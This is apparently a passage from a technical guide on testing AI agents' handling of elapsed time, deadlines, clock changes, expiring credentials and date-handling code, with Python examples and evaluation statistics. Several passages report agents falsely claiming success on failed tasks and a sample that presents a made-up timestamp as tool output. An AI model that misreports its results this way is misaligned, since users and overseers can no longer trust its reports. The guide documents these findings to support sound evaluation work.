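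Agents are much better at estimating how long a finished run took if the session contains evidence of the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this on 23 finished tasks. Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07 with the full session, but by 5.38 after they removed timestamps and other time cues. Without the cues, Fable and Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6. The agents' estimates therefore depend largely on text such as log entries, file dates and tool durations. When the agents had a tool that reported the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact, so a harness can easily fix this problem by providing one.

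Past runtimes may also help models forecast new ones. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how long AI training and inference jobs would take. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 five examples with known runtimes substantially reduced its error for text generation, though the benefit varied for other kinds of timing. Agents use such predictions when they wait for a background job. *Learning to Wait* (2025) scores how long agents wait before checking whether a job is done, penalising both frequent checks and long delays.

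### Acting before a deadline

Agents that know a deadline may still fail to act in time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within four, five or six minutes. The simulation deducted the time each message would take to say aloud. When the agents were told the limit only at the start, the chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. Showing the seconds left at every turn raised this to 32%. When the limit was five to nine turns rather than a number of minutes, the same model reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so it was able to negotiate.

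A repeated message to act urgently, with no numbers, worked even better than the countdown. Instructions to keep track of the time raised GPT-5.1's rate from 1.7% to 35.7% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. *Timely Machine* (2026) also found that existing models did not adapt their reasoning to a time budget, and improved this with reinforcement learning. Testers should run deadline tests with and without a countdown, because a good score with a countdown is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in a harness without one.

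### Four tests of elapsed time

These results suggest four tests. Published studies cover part of the booking test, but none appears to have run the other three.

| Test | What happens | Comparison run | Run by a study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before a booking | The user confirms three days later | The user confirms after two minutes | In part |
| Midnight or a clock change | The date or offset changes during the session | The same session at an ordinary time | Not yet |
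| Expiring credential | Access ends 15 minutes into a 20-minute task | Access lasts 30 minutes | Not yet |
| Clock set back | The system clock loses ten minutes | The clock runs normally | Not yet |

### A long pause before a booking

An agent finds a hotel room for $140 on Monday and asks whether to book it. The user replies "Yes, go ahead" on Thursday, when the simulated hotel charges $190. The booking tool accepts the request at the new price without a warning. The agent should check the price and ask the user before paying more. In the comparison run, the user replies after two minutes and the price is still $140, so the agent should book the room without asking again. The agent needs timestamps or a clock tool in both runs.

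Cheng and colleagues included hotel and flight bookings, but their score would not be enough here because the booking is a tool call. An agent that spent $190 on a booking without asking would still pass.

In another version, the user replies after the check-in date. The agent should point out that the date has passed and ask what the user wants, without assuming that the trip took place. This version is similar to the test by Su and colleagues, except that a mistake here costs money.

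### A session that crosses midnight or a clock change

Suppose a session starts at 23:50 on 31 December 2026. The agent has to process files for 20 minutes and then save a report under the date on which it finished, 1 January 2027. The tester can see from the log whether the agent read the clock again or reused the date from the start of the session. Starting the same session at 20:50 gives a comparison in which the date doesn't change.

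To test a clock change, the tester can include a request to work for a set time. If the user asks for 30 minutes of work at 01:50 in New York on 14 March 2027, just before the clocks go forward, the agent should stop at 03:20. An agent that plans to stop at 02:20 will see 03:00 after ten minutes and conclude that its time is up. If the user makes the same request at 01:50 on 7 November 2027, just before the clocks go back, the agent should stop at the second 01:20. An agent that waits for 02:20 will work for 90 minutes, ten before the change and 80 after it.

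The machine has to show New York time, because UTC has no clock changes. The tester should measure the actual duration with a timer outside the machine, and make the same request a week before the clock change for comparison. If an agent already misjudges the duration of ordinary requests by a factor of nearly three, this test will reveal little about how it handles clock changes.

*Gaia2* (2026) has tasks that would suit this test, such as sending someone a message every 30 seconds for five minutes. If that task started at 01:58 on 14 March and the clock went forward from 02:00 to 03:00, an agent that stopped once the clock passed 02:03 would send messages for only two minutes.

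### A credential that expires during a task

An agent has to upload 40 files at 30 seconds each, which takes 20 minutes. Its access token, a temporary password for the service, expires after 15 minutes, when the agent has uploaded 30 files. The agent can read the expiry time in a file and renew the token with a tool. It should renew the token before it expires, or renew it after the first failed upload and then upload the remaining ten files without repeating any. If the tester removes the renewal tool, the agent should report that ten files were not uploaded. It should not use another person's token that is in the folder.

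Several studies have tested how agents react to related failures. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a tool requires authentication during a task and rejects every retry. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests faults that include invalid or outdated authority, and checks for unauthorised actions. To pass the permission test in *AgentCheck* (2026), an agent must report the failure without working around it. These tests do not cover whether an agent can foresee a failure from the expiry time and its own speed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found almost no work on retiring tokens when their authority ends.

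### A clock that jumps backwards

At 10:00 the user asks for 20 minutes of work. At 10:12 the tester sets the system clock back ten minutes, to 10:02. An agent that waits for the clock to show 10:20 will work for 30 minutes in total, while one that uses a monotonic clock will stop on time. Files saved just before the change will have timestamps in the future, so the agent has a chance to notice the jump and report it. A virtual machine is safer for this test because libfaketime also changes the monotonic clock by default.

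The closest experiment, *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026), shifted the timestamps in one part of an AI service. Messages then appeared in the logs to arrive before they were sent. The experiment did not change the system clock or involve an agent's decisions.

Falsifying the clock is probably a harder test than planting a wrong date in a document. In *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a forged date in a note did not change any decision in 30 runs, because the models checked the system clock.

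Very old dates can cause tools to fail even when the agent has made no mistake. In one group of AgentTime tasks, the researchers' software dated every submitted file 1 January 1970. Many agents had packaged their programs with Python's `zipapp`, which rejects files dated before 1980. As a result, 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and scored zero until the researchers changed the dates to 2000 and regraded the submissions.

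## Testing the date-handling code that agents write

Agents also write programs that stay in use after the session ends. A date fault in these programs may not appear until the next clock change or leap day, so testers have to run the code on other dates as well as the current one. They should also check any tests the agent wrote, because the user may rely on them later.

### What 151 Python bugs have in common

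Past bugs are a guide to what agents' date-handling code is likely to get wrong. *It's About Time* (Tiwari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 151 date and time bugs, with their fixes, from open-source Python projects on GitHub. It classifies the bugs by the concept involved, the operation that went wrong and the underlying cause, and assesses how severe each bug was, how easy it was to detect and how large the fix was.

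Time zones caused the most mistakes. In more than half of the bugs, the program constructed a date or time value incorrectly, so a tester should inspect values as soon as the code creates them or reads them from a file. The bugs often occurred because developers misunderstood a library, for example what it assumes by default or how it treats unusual input. Most of the bugs were inside a single function, and developers could fix them by changing a few lines.

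A bug with a small fix can still cause serious harm. The Azure outage of 2012 began with code that added one to a year. The sample also contains only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, so it probably underrepresents silent failures. It covers open-source projects in general, so it doesn't show how often AI agents make these mistakes, or whether they make more of them than people do.

### Why ordinary tests miss date faults

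Programmers check their code with a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code's functions and compare the results with expected values. A build server often runs the suite after every change.

If a function reads the current date, its tests check it only for the day they run, which is nearly always an ordinary one. Before the leap day of 2016, Microsoft (2016) warned developers that tests were not enough unless they also replaced the clock. Even a real leap day may not expose a bug. *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug* points out that if nobody uses the affected feature that day, the bug stays for another four years and people grow more confident in the code.

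Many build servers are set to UTC, which has no clock changes. Code that confuses local time with UTC gives the right answer on these machines. VMware's *The passing of time and all of its crimes* describes time-zone faults that appear when someone runs the test suite on a machine in another zone. According to *The pitfalls of datetime*, in the documentation for the Python date library whenever, mistakes with the standard `datetime` module often appear only in production.

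Hand-picked examples tend to be easy. The Daily WTF's *The UI Annoyance*, a story that starts on the first day of a month, describes a faulty function that formatted timestamps for a web page. The example in the function's documentation was 14:55 UTC on 22 June 2018, which is 10:55 on the same day in New York. An example at 02:00 UTC on 1 July would have been more useful, because it was still 22:00 on 30 June in New York.

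Some tests calculate the expected value with the code they are supposed to check. Nash, writing for the programming site freeCodeCamp, gives the example of a web page that shows today's date. If the test formats the date with the same library as the page, and the library starts to print "JAN" instead of "Jan", the page and the expected value change together and the test still passes.

### A time without a zone

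Python lets a programmer create a time with no zone or offset, known as a naive time. UTC offsets range from -12:00 to +14:00, so a naive time could stand for any moment in a 26-hour span, as Zagorsky explains in the conference talk *Handling Timezones in Python*.

```
from datetime import datetime, timedelta, timezone

deadline = datetime(2027, 1, 15, 17, 0)   # the programmer means UTC
deadline.timestamp()   # server on UTC:       1800032400.0
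                       # laptop in New York:  1800050400.0
```

The two results differ by 18,000 seconds, or five hours, because `timestamp()` reads a naive value as the machine's local time. The correct form states the zone:

```
deadline = datetime(2027, 1, 15, 17, 0, tzinfo=timezone.utc)
```

The function `datetime.utcnow()` makes this mistake easy because it returns the UTC time as a naive value, meaning one with no time zone attached. *Stop using utcnow and utcfromtimestamp* (2019) recommends `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` instead. The article also explains that converting a naive value to another zone raised an error in Python 2, whereas Python 3 treats the value as the machine's local time and raises no error.

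To catch this fault, a tester can run the agent's code twice, once with the machine set to UTC and once with it set to New York time. The results should be identical.

### A time that does not exist

As described earlier, Python accepts 02:30 on 14 March 2027 in New York, although the clocks skip that time. To detect it, a program can convert the time to UTC and back:

```
from zoneinfo import ZoneInfo

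NY = ZoneInfo("America/New_York")

def check_exists(t):
    back = t.astimezone(timezone.utc).astimezone(t.tzinfo)
    if back != t:
        raise ValueError("This local time does not exist")
    return t

check_exists(datetime(2027, 3, 14, 2, 30, tzinfo=NY))   # error
check_exists(datetime(2027, 3, 15, 2, 30, tzinfo=NY))   # accepted
```

The first time comes back as 03:30, so the function rejects it. The second comes back unchanged.

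This check does not flag a repeated hour because both occurrences come back with the same clock time. Setting `fold=1` on the value selects the second occurrence.

### Arithmetic that ignores a clock change

Suppose a car park in New York charges by the hour. A car enters at 22:00 on 13 March 2027 and leaves at 06:00 the next morning, after the clocks have gone forward.

```
entry = datetime(2027, 3, 13, 22, 0, tzinfo=NY)
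leave = datetime(2027, 3, 14, 6, 0, tzinfo=NY)

leave - entry   # 8:00:00, one hour too many

leave.astimezone(timezone.utc) - entry.astimezone(timezone.utc)   # 7:00:00
```

When both values have the same zone object, Python subtracts the clock times and ignores the offsets. If the exit time used the zone America/Toronto, whose clocks match New York's, Python would convert both values to UTC first and return seven hours. A test that mixes the two zones can therefore pass even though the code overcharges every driver who parks overnight on that date.

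Addition works the same way. `entry + timedelta(hours=24)` gives 22:00 on 14 March, only 23 hours later. That is right for a daily reminder but wrong for a 24-hour parking ticket, which should expire at 23:00:

```
(entry.astimezone(timezone.utc) + timedelta(hours=24)).astimezone(NY)
```

### The timestamp in 138,000 files

When agents write examples and tests, they often make up dates, and some of these dates are very common. In *Why is 2024-01-15T10:30:00Z in 138,000 GitHub files?*, Iain (2026) used GitHub's code search to compare this timestamp with the same time on each of the other days from 8 to 22 January 2024. Those timestamps each appeared in between 234 and 4,688 files. Midnight on 1 January 2024 appears in more files, about 305,000, but a programmer has an obvious reason to choose the start of a year.

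For 180 of the files, Iain checked when the line was added. The earliest addition was on 20 January 2025, which is evidence against everyone having copied the line from an older document.

Iain then looked for models that write the timestamp unprompted, searching about half a million answers published by LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The search ignored timestamps that the user had supplied. No model in the mid-2024 collection wrote the timestamp. In a 2025 collection, four answers contained it, three from Claude Opus 4 and one from Claude Sonnet 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never wrote it.

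This is weak evidence for the origin of 138,000 files. Claude 4 was released in May 2025, four months after the earliest copy that Iain found on GitHub, so something else wrote the timestamp first. In answers from July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it twice, but so did Qwen 3.5 and Laguna, two models from other companies, which may have picked it up from Claude or from GitHub. The file counts are GitHub's estimates. Even if the 180 files were a random sample, finding none from 2024 would be consistent with up to about 2,300 files from that year among the 138,000.

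Other models also repeat particular timestamps. Gemini 2.5 made up a timestamp in 75 of the answers, and in 21 of them it was 10:30 on 27 October 2023. This seems to happen because the model has no access to the current date. When Iain asked Claude Code and Codex for examples on 5 December 2026, their harnesses had given them the date, and every timestamp they wrote was from that day.

About half of the copies are in documentation, where an old example date does little harm, but elsewhere it can mislead. A GitHub repository for testing agent workflows posts a message several times a day that gives 2024-01-15T10:30:00Z as the current time, "successfully retrieved using MCP tool" (MCP is a standard for connecting models to tools). The message is a prewritten sample, and no tool retrieved the time. A test that checks only for a valid timestamp would accept this message, so the tester should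 compare the reported time with a real clock.

### How a fixed date hides a fault or causes a false alarm

A test with a fixed date can only find faults that appear on that date. The table shows which faults a test with 2024-01-15T10:30:00Z would catch.

| Fault in the code | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the UTC date instead of the user's local date | Almost never | It is 15 January everywhere from Hawaii to Auckland |
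| Always uses -05:00 for New York | No | The offset is right in January |
| Adds one to the year | No | 15 January 2025 exists |
| Adds 365 days instead of a year | Yes | The result is 14 January 2025 |
| Swaps the day and the month | Yes | There is no month 15 |

For a user in New York, 2027-07-01T02:00:00Z is a better choice. The local time is 22:00 on 30 June, so the day, the month and the offset all differ from what careless code would produce. This test catches every fault in the table except adding one to the year, which the tester can catch with 29 February 2028.

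Fixed dates can also make a test fail when the code is fine. *Waiting to never happen* (2022) describes a sample reservation for 20:15 on 1 April 2022, in a code base written mostly in 2020. The test needed a date that was not in the past, and this one had seemed far in the future. The expired test certificates described earlier caused the same kind of false alarm.

This situation makes a good task for an agent. The tester supplies a suite that passed yesterday and fails today, although nobody has changed the code, and asks the agent to repair it. If the agent moves the reservation to 2028, the test will fail again in 2028. If it removes the rule against past reservations, the test will pass but the program will be broken. Replacing the date with "one month from today" avoids the expiry, but the test may then fail on the 31st if the next month is shorter. The best repair sets both the current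 date and the reservation date to constant values in the test.

### Passing the clock in as a parameter

Fixing the current date is easy if the function receives it from outside. VMware recommends designing programs this way, and adds that it makes the code easier to reuse. Here is a function that decides whether an invoice is overdue:

```
def is_overdue(due, now, zone):
    return now.astimezone(zone).date() > due
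```

A version that called `date.today()` would use the server's date. For an invoice due in Denver on 28 February 2027, a server on UTC would report it overdue from 17:00 that afternoon, Denver time. With the clock as a parameter, a test can check the moments around the real deadline:

```
from datetime import date

due = date(2027, 2, 28)
denver = ZoneInfo("America/Denver")

before = datetime(2027, 3, 1, 6, 59, tzinfo=timezone.utc)   # 23:59 in Denver
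after = datetime(2027, 3, 1, 7, 0, tzinfo=timezone.utc)     # midnight

assert not is_overdue(due, before, denver)
assert is_overdue(due, after, denver)
```

Both checks are necessary, since a function that always returned `False` would pass the first.

The tester can specify these parameters in the task and then run hidden tests on the agent's code. If the task leaves the design open, the code may read the system clock directly, and the tester will need a fake-time tool to run it on another date. It is also worth recording whether the agent chose a design that others can test.

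### Generating inputs near boundary dates

A year contains about 32 million seconds, and *Running your code in the future* points out that nobody could run a full test for each of them. A program can generate test inputs instead, but purely random inputs are inefficient. New York's missing hour is only one of the 8,760 hours on a 365-day calendar, so a thousand random local times from 2027 have about an 11% chance of including one in that hour. The program should therefore choose many of its inputs close to boundary dates.

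A test may reach the faulty line and still miss the bug. *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing* (2021) describes a bug in a Java function that builds a time zone from a number of hours and minutes. The function wrongly rejected all negative minutes, so a program could not pass it -4 hours and -30 minutes. An input of -4 hours and -150 minutes runs the same faulty line but does not reveal the bug, because the function should reject that input anyway. A standard test generator reached the faulty code in 90% of its runs, with an average of about 26 tests that did so, but detected the bug in only 70% (14 of 20).

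Generated inputs also need expected results. One solution is to check a property that should always hold. For example, if a program writes a moment as New York time and reads it back, it should get the same moment:

```
changes = [datetime(2027, 3, 14, 7, tzinfo=timezone.utc),
           datetime(2027, 11, 7, 6, tzinfo=timezone.utc)]

for change in changes:
    for seconds in (-3600, -1, 0, 1, 3600):
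        t = change + timedelta(seconds=seconds)
        assert read(write(t)).timestamp() == t.timestamp()
```

Here `write` and `read` are the agent's functions. If `write` leaves out the offset, 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 7 November are both written as 01:00, and the check fails for at least one of them. The code compares Unix times because Python's `==` treats a time in the repeated hour as different from the same moment in another zone.

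A property check can miss a fault that `write` and `read` share. If both treat New York time as UTC, every moment comes back unchanged and the check passes. The suite should therefore also include some expected results that a person or a second library has calculated independently.

### Running the suite on other dates and in other zones

Existing tests can find more faults if the tester changes the conditions they run under. *Running your code in the future* describes a simple change, running the suite regularly with the clock set 90 days ahead. With daily runs, the suite would reach New York's clock change of 14 March 2027 on 14 December 2026, giving developers three months to fix any fault. The reservation test would have started failing around 1 January 2022 instead of in April.

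A daily run has gaps, though. If it always starts at noon, it never tests the missing hour.

An agent test can't wait for dates to arrive, so the tester should run the finished code on several dates straight away. The following Linux commands run a Python suite on three dates in each of four zones, using the fake-time tool described earlier:

```
for zone in UTC America/New_York Asia/Kathmandu Pacific/Kiritimati; do
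    for day in 2027-03-14 2028-02-29 2028-12-31; do
        TZ=$zone faketime "$day 12:00" pytest
    done
done
```

Kathmandu is 5 hours 45 minutes ahead of UTC, and at noon on Kiritimati the UTC date is still the previous day. A test that passes in one zone and fails in another usually depends on the machine's local time. ConvertTime, a company that makes time-zone tools, also recommends using a fixed release of the time-zone database, since otherwise a test may fail because a new law changed a zone's rules. When testing an agent's code, the tester can repeat the runs with a second release to see whether the code picks up new rules.

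### Static checks

Static checkers search a program's code for suspicious patterns without running it. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these tools could find common kinds of serious date bugs and perhaps fix them automatically.

SonarSource's *Write Clean Code with Python Date & Time Libraries* lists existing checks for impossible values, such as a month of 13, and for 12-hour times without AM or PM. Another rule concerns pytz, an older time-zone library. If a programmer passes a pytz zone for New York directly to `datetime`, the result has the offset -04:56, which predates the introduction of standard time in 1883. An agent that learned from old code may well repeat this mistake.

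GitHub's code scanner has checks for leap-year bugs in C and C++. One of them, *Unchecked return value for time conversion function*, looks for programs that convert a date without checking whether the conversion succeeded. The conversion can fail if the program has added one to the year in a 29 February date.

A tester can easily run a static check on everything an agent writes, but the check can't determine what the user wanted. The same line of code that adds 24 hours to a New York time is correct for a reminder and wrong for a parking ticket. The tester can also search for repeated timestamps, for instance with `git grep '2024-01-15T10:30'`, and then look at what each test is supposed to check.

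### A coding task with hidden dates

The car park can become a complete test. The tester asks the agent to write a function that charges $3 for each hour a car has actually been parked in New York, along with tests for it. The task doesn't mention clock changes. The tester then runs the function on these cases, all in 2027:

| Car enters | Car leaves | Right fee | Fee from subtracting clock times |
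|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February, 22:00 | 14 February, 06:00 | $24 | $24 |
| 13 March, 22:00 | 14 March, 06:00 | $21 | $24 |
| 6 November, 22:00 | 7 November, 06:00 | $27 | $24 |
| 7 November, first 01:10 | 7 November, second 01:10 | $3 | $0 |

The last case is possible only if the function's inputs distinguish the two occurrences of 01:10, so the tester should specify inputs with offsets.

The agent's own tests need a separate check. The tester replaces the agent's function with one that subtracts clock times, then runs the agent's tests. If they all still pass, the agent did not test a clock change, even if its function handles one correctly. A second faulty version could ignore the offsets and read every time in the machine's local zone. The tests should also pass with a correct function, because a suite that always fails would fail on both faulty versions too.

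## Scoring the tests against ordinary dates

If an agent fails a quarter of its tasks on a day when clocks change, the clock change may be the cause, or the tasks may be hard on any date. To separate the two, the tester runs the same tasks on the day of the clock change and on an ordinary date, then compares the failure rates. The difference is an estimate of the date's effect.

### Choosing the ordinary date

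Suppose the task is a backup at 02:30 in New York on Sunday 14 March 2027, when the clocks skip that time. Sunday 7 March is a good comparison because it has the same weekday, month and year. Adding Sunday 21 March, when New York has moved to -04:00, helps show whether a failure on the 14th comes from the missing hour or from a wrong offset. An agent that always uses -05:00 will pass on the 7th but fail on both the 14th and the 21st.

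The actual time at which the tests are run can also affect scores. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for almost three months, and its accuracy varied with the hour and the weekday. The software setup can also change results. In a pilot for *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), upgrading one library changed 10 of 32 responses, and processing four prompts at a time instead of one changed 28. The tester should therefore run both halves of a pair close together, in random order, with the same software setup.

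An ordinary date can affect a model's output. *The Date You Didn't Set* tried all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 in the models' instructions and found that some shifted the output more than others. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's scores vary with the date, and that some providers add the real date to the prompt without showing it. It is therefore safer to compare a test date with two or three ordinary dates than with one. The tester can also compare pairs of ordinary dates. If the results within those pairs differ as much as they do within the boundary pairs, the clock change is probably not the cause of the difference.

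### An invented example with 200 pairs

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 200 tasks, each once on a boundary date and once on an ordinary date.

| | Passes on the ordinary date | Fails on the ordinary date |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the boundary date | 144 | 6 |
| Fails on the boundary date | 30 | 20 |

The agent fails 50 tasks (25%) on the boundary date and 26 (13%) on the ordinary one, a difference of 12 percentage points. In 164 pairs the result is the same on both dates, so only the other 36 count towards the difference. If the date had no effect, each of the 36 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 36 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 6:

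```
p = 2 × [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + ... + C(36,6)] / 2^36 ≈ 0.00007
```

Here C(36,6) is the number of ways to choose 6 pairs out of 36. In Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(6, 36).pvalue` gives the same result. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, uses an approximation when 25 or more pairs differ, which gives about 0.00013 here. With either result, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

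The p-value does not show how large the effect is, so the tester should also report an interval. Here the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. If the two sets of results came from unrelated tasks, it would be wider, from about 4 to 20. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing helps when the same questions are hard in both conditions, because subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty.

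Small tests can detect only consistent effects. If five pairs differ and all five failures are on the boundary date, p is 0.06; with six, it is 0.03.

The calculation also assumes 200 separate tasks. Twenty tasks with ten pairs each would give much less information, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for this grouping can more than triple the standard error. A simple solution is to average the differences within each task and analyze the 20 averages.

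Testing many dates also makes false alarms more likely. With six boundary dates and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one is about 26% if the tests are independent. Multiplying each p-value by six corrects for this. The example's p-value would then be 0.0004, which is still convincing. Comparisons of several models need a similar correction, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows with six models.

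Testers should choose the measure and the statistical test before they see any results, because the choice of test can change the conclusion. In 2023, Rob Lynch told GPT-4 Turbo that it was May in 477 runs and December in another 477. The December answers were about 5% shorter, and a t-test gave a p-value below 0.000001. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, the researcher Ian Arawjo objected that the lengths were not normally distributed, applied a different test and found no significant difference.

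### Covering every pair of settings in 30 runs

A tester can vary more than the date. Six dates, five time zones, four sources of the date, three tasks and two tool settings make 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 combinations. Most faults do not require a particular combination of all five factors. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, one or two factors cause most software failures. A bulletin, NIST (2016), adds that no known failure had involved more than six.

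A tester can therefore aim to include every pair of values at least once, such as each date with each zone and each zone with each task. This takes at least 30 runs, because the dates and zones alone form 6 × 5 pairs. For these numbers, 30 runs are also enough:

```
from itertools import combinations

sizes = [6, 5, 4, 3, 2]   # dates, zones, date sources, tasks, tool settings
runs = [(d, z, (d + z) % 5 % 4, (d + 2*z) % 5 % 3, (d + 3*z) % 5 % 2)
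        for d in range(6) for z in range(5)]

for i, j in combinations(range(5), 2):
    assert len({(r[i], r[j]) for r in runs}) == sizes[i] * sizes[j]
```

Each run is a list of five numbers that stand for the chosen values, and the last two lines check that no pair is missing. A set of runs that includes every pair is called a covering array. Tools such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), can generate one for other numbers of values. Adding an ordinary partner for each run brings the total to 60.

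Some date faults appear only when three particular values are combined. An outdated library gives the wrong time for Vancouver only after 1 November 2026, so the fault depends on the tool setting, the zone and the date. A set of tests that covers every pair of values may miss it. Covering every group of three would take at least 120 runs, so adding known dangerous combinations by hand takes fewer runs. The tester also has to check which combinations are boundary cases, because a clock-change date in one zone can be an ordinary date in another, as 14 March 2027 is in London.

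Thirty runs are enough to find faults but not to measure how often they occur. When a run fails, the tester should repeat it and then change one value at a time to find the cause.

### Repeated runs

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of completing a nightly job eight nights in a row, if the runs are independent.

Two common measures for repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass^k is usually the right one for date tests, because an agent that sends invoices needs to get every due date right. If a task has c successes in m runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is C(c,k) / C(m,k). With nine successes in ten runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 126 of them include no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%.

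The average success rate can hide very different behaviour:

| Agent | Average success | Tasks with eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same one task in ten | 90% | 90% |
| Fails every task 10% of the time | 90% | 43% |

The first pattern is typical of a date fault in a library, which causes the same failure every time. Such a fault is easier to fix, but retrying will not avoid it.

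*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation in 60,000 runs of coding agents. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores still varied when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was set to zero. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

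An agent that completes 300 independent runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Adding tasks is often more useful than adding runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides the uncertainty in a score into variation between runs and variation between tasks. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the variation between runs, so 300 successful runs of a single backup task on 14 March are weak evidence about how an agent will handle invoices on 29 February. In an example by Miller, where difficulty is spread evenly, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

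### What reliability studies say about changed environments

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study so far, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five runs per task, and measured consistency, robustness to changes, safety, and whether agents could predict their own failures. They found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability.

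To measure robustness to a changed environment, the researchers altered the format of the tools' data, for example by reordering fields or writing 2025-01-15 as "Jan 15, 2025". Most models did nearly as well as before. This is encouraging for agents that read dates from several systems, but it doesn't show how well they handle boundary dates, because changing the format doesn't change the right answer. The researchers note that they tested only a subset of the changes agents meet in practice, and they recommend repeating tests at regular intervals because the world changes after an agent passes.

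Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found a larger effect from cosmetic changes to a computer's screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 also did somewhat worse, though the change was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's results hardly changed. Part of the disagreement with Rabanser and colleagues may come from the measure, since they compared average accuracy. In relative terms, Claude's average success in this study fell by only 4%, while its success in all three runs fell by 9%. Testers should report both measures for boundary dates.

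Clearer instructions helped more than a stable screen. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. An unclearly worded date task may therefore produce inconsistent results even when the agent handles the date well.

### Classifying failures by cause

A failure rate does not tell a developer what to repair. Five causes cover most failures in date tests:

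| Cause | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | The agent assumes that it is still 2025 | The log shows no date, or shows a different one |
| Outdated rule | Vancouver at -08:00 in December 2026 | A newer database release gives the right answer |
| Arithmetic | Right offsets, but the agent adds the difference instead of subtracting it | A date library gives the right answer from the same inputs |
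| Library misuse | Code accepts 02:30 on 14 March 2027 | The library is current, but the code skips a necessary check |
| Wrong action | The agent works out 03:30 but enters 02:30 | The right time is in the log but not in the calendar |

If a run contains several errors, the tester should classify it by the earliest one that would have made the result wrong on its own, and list the others. If the cause is unclear, the tester can supply the right date, then the right rule, then working code, and see which one makes the run succeed. The tester should count answers in the wrong format separately.

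*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) removes runs that failed because of the infrastructure rather than the agent, such as those that ran out of credit, before it scores five repeats of each task. Date tests need more care, because a tool crash that happens only on 29 February may be the fault the tester is looking for. The tester should discard a failed run only if the cause of the failure has nothing to do with the date, and should then discard the run paired with it too.

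The opposite error is harder to see. *EnvOS* (2026) warns that a change to a test environment can fail silently and corrupt the score. If a fake clock does not start and the tester has not checked the time that each tool reads, the agent gets credit for a boundary date when it worked on an ordinary one.

### Counting silent failures

For each failure, the tester should also record whether the agent reported success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often agents reported success on tasks they had failed in two existing benchmarks, neither of them about dates.

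| Setting | Share of failures in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 3% |
| Coding agents using personal apps | 75.8% |

In the telecom tasks, a simulated user could check the result independently, which may explain the low figure. The last row includes only agents that stated whether they had succeeded, and it comes from much older models, such as GPT-4o.

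Other language models did poorly at spotting these failures. Advani had five models judge the customer-service runs, using several prompts. Given one false claim of success and one real success, the best judge would have rated the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The judges tended to rate runs as successful when the closing message was confident. Comparing the calendar or job log with the answer key avoids this problem.

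Sometimes a tool ignores a badly formatted input and returns results without an error. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) searched a business database with a filter for the number of employees. The search returned 28,417 results when the filter was written as "51,200". When it was written as "51-200", the search returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no filter, and gave no error. A calendar service that ignored a badly formatted date would return events from every day of the year. A tester can include such a service and see whether the agent notices that some events are outside the requested dates.

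*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% were found by a person reading the output. The system had 4,286 unit tests, as well as 67 automatic checks that passed for months because they were running empty code. Before trusting a scoring program, the tester should give it a deliberately wrong result, such as a meeting scheduled an hour late, and confirm that it reports a failure.

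### Grading severity

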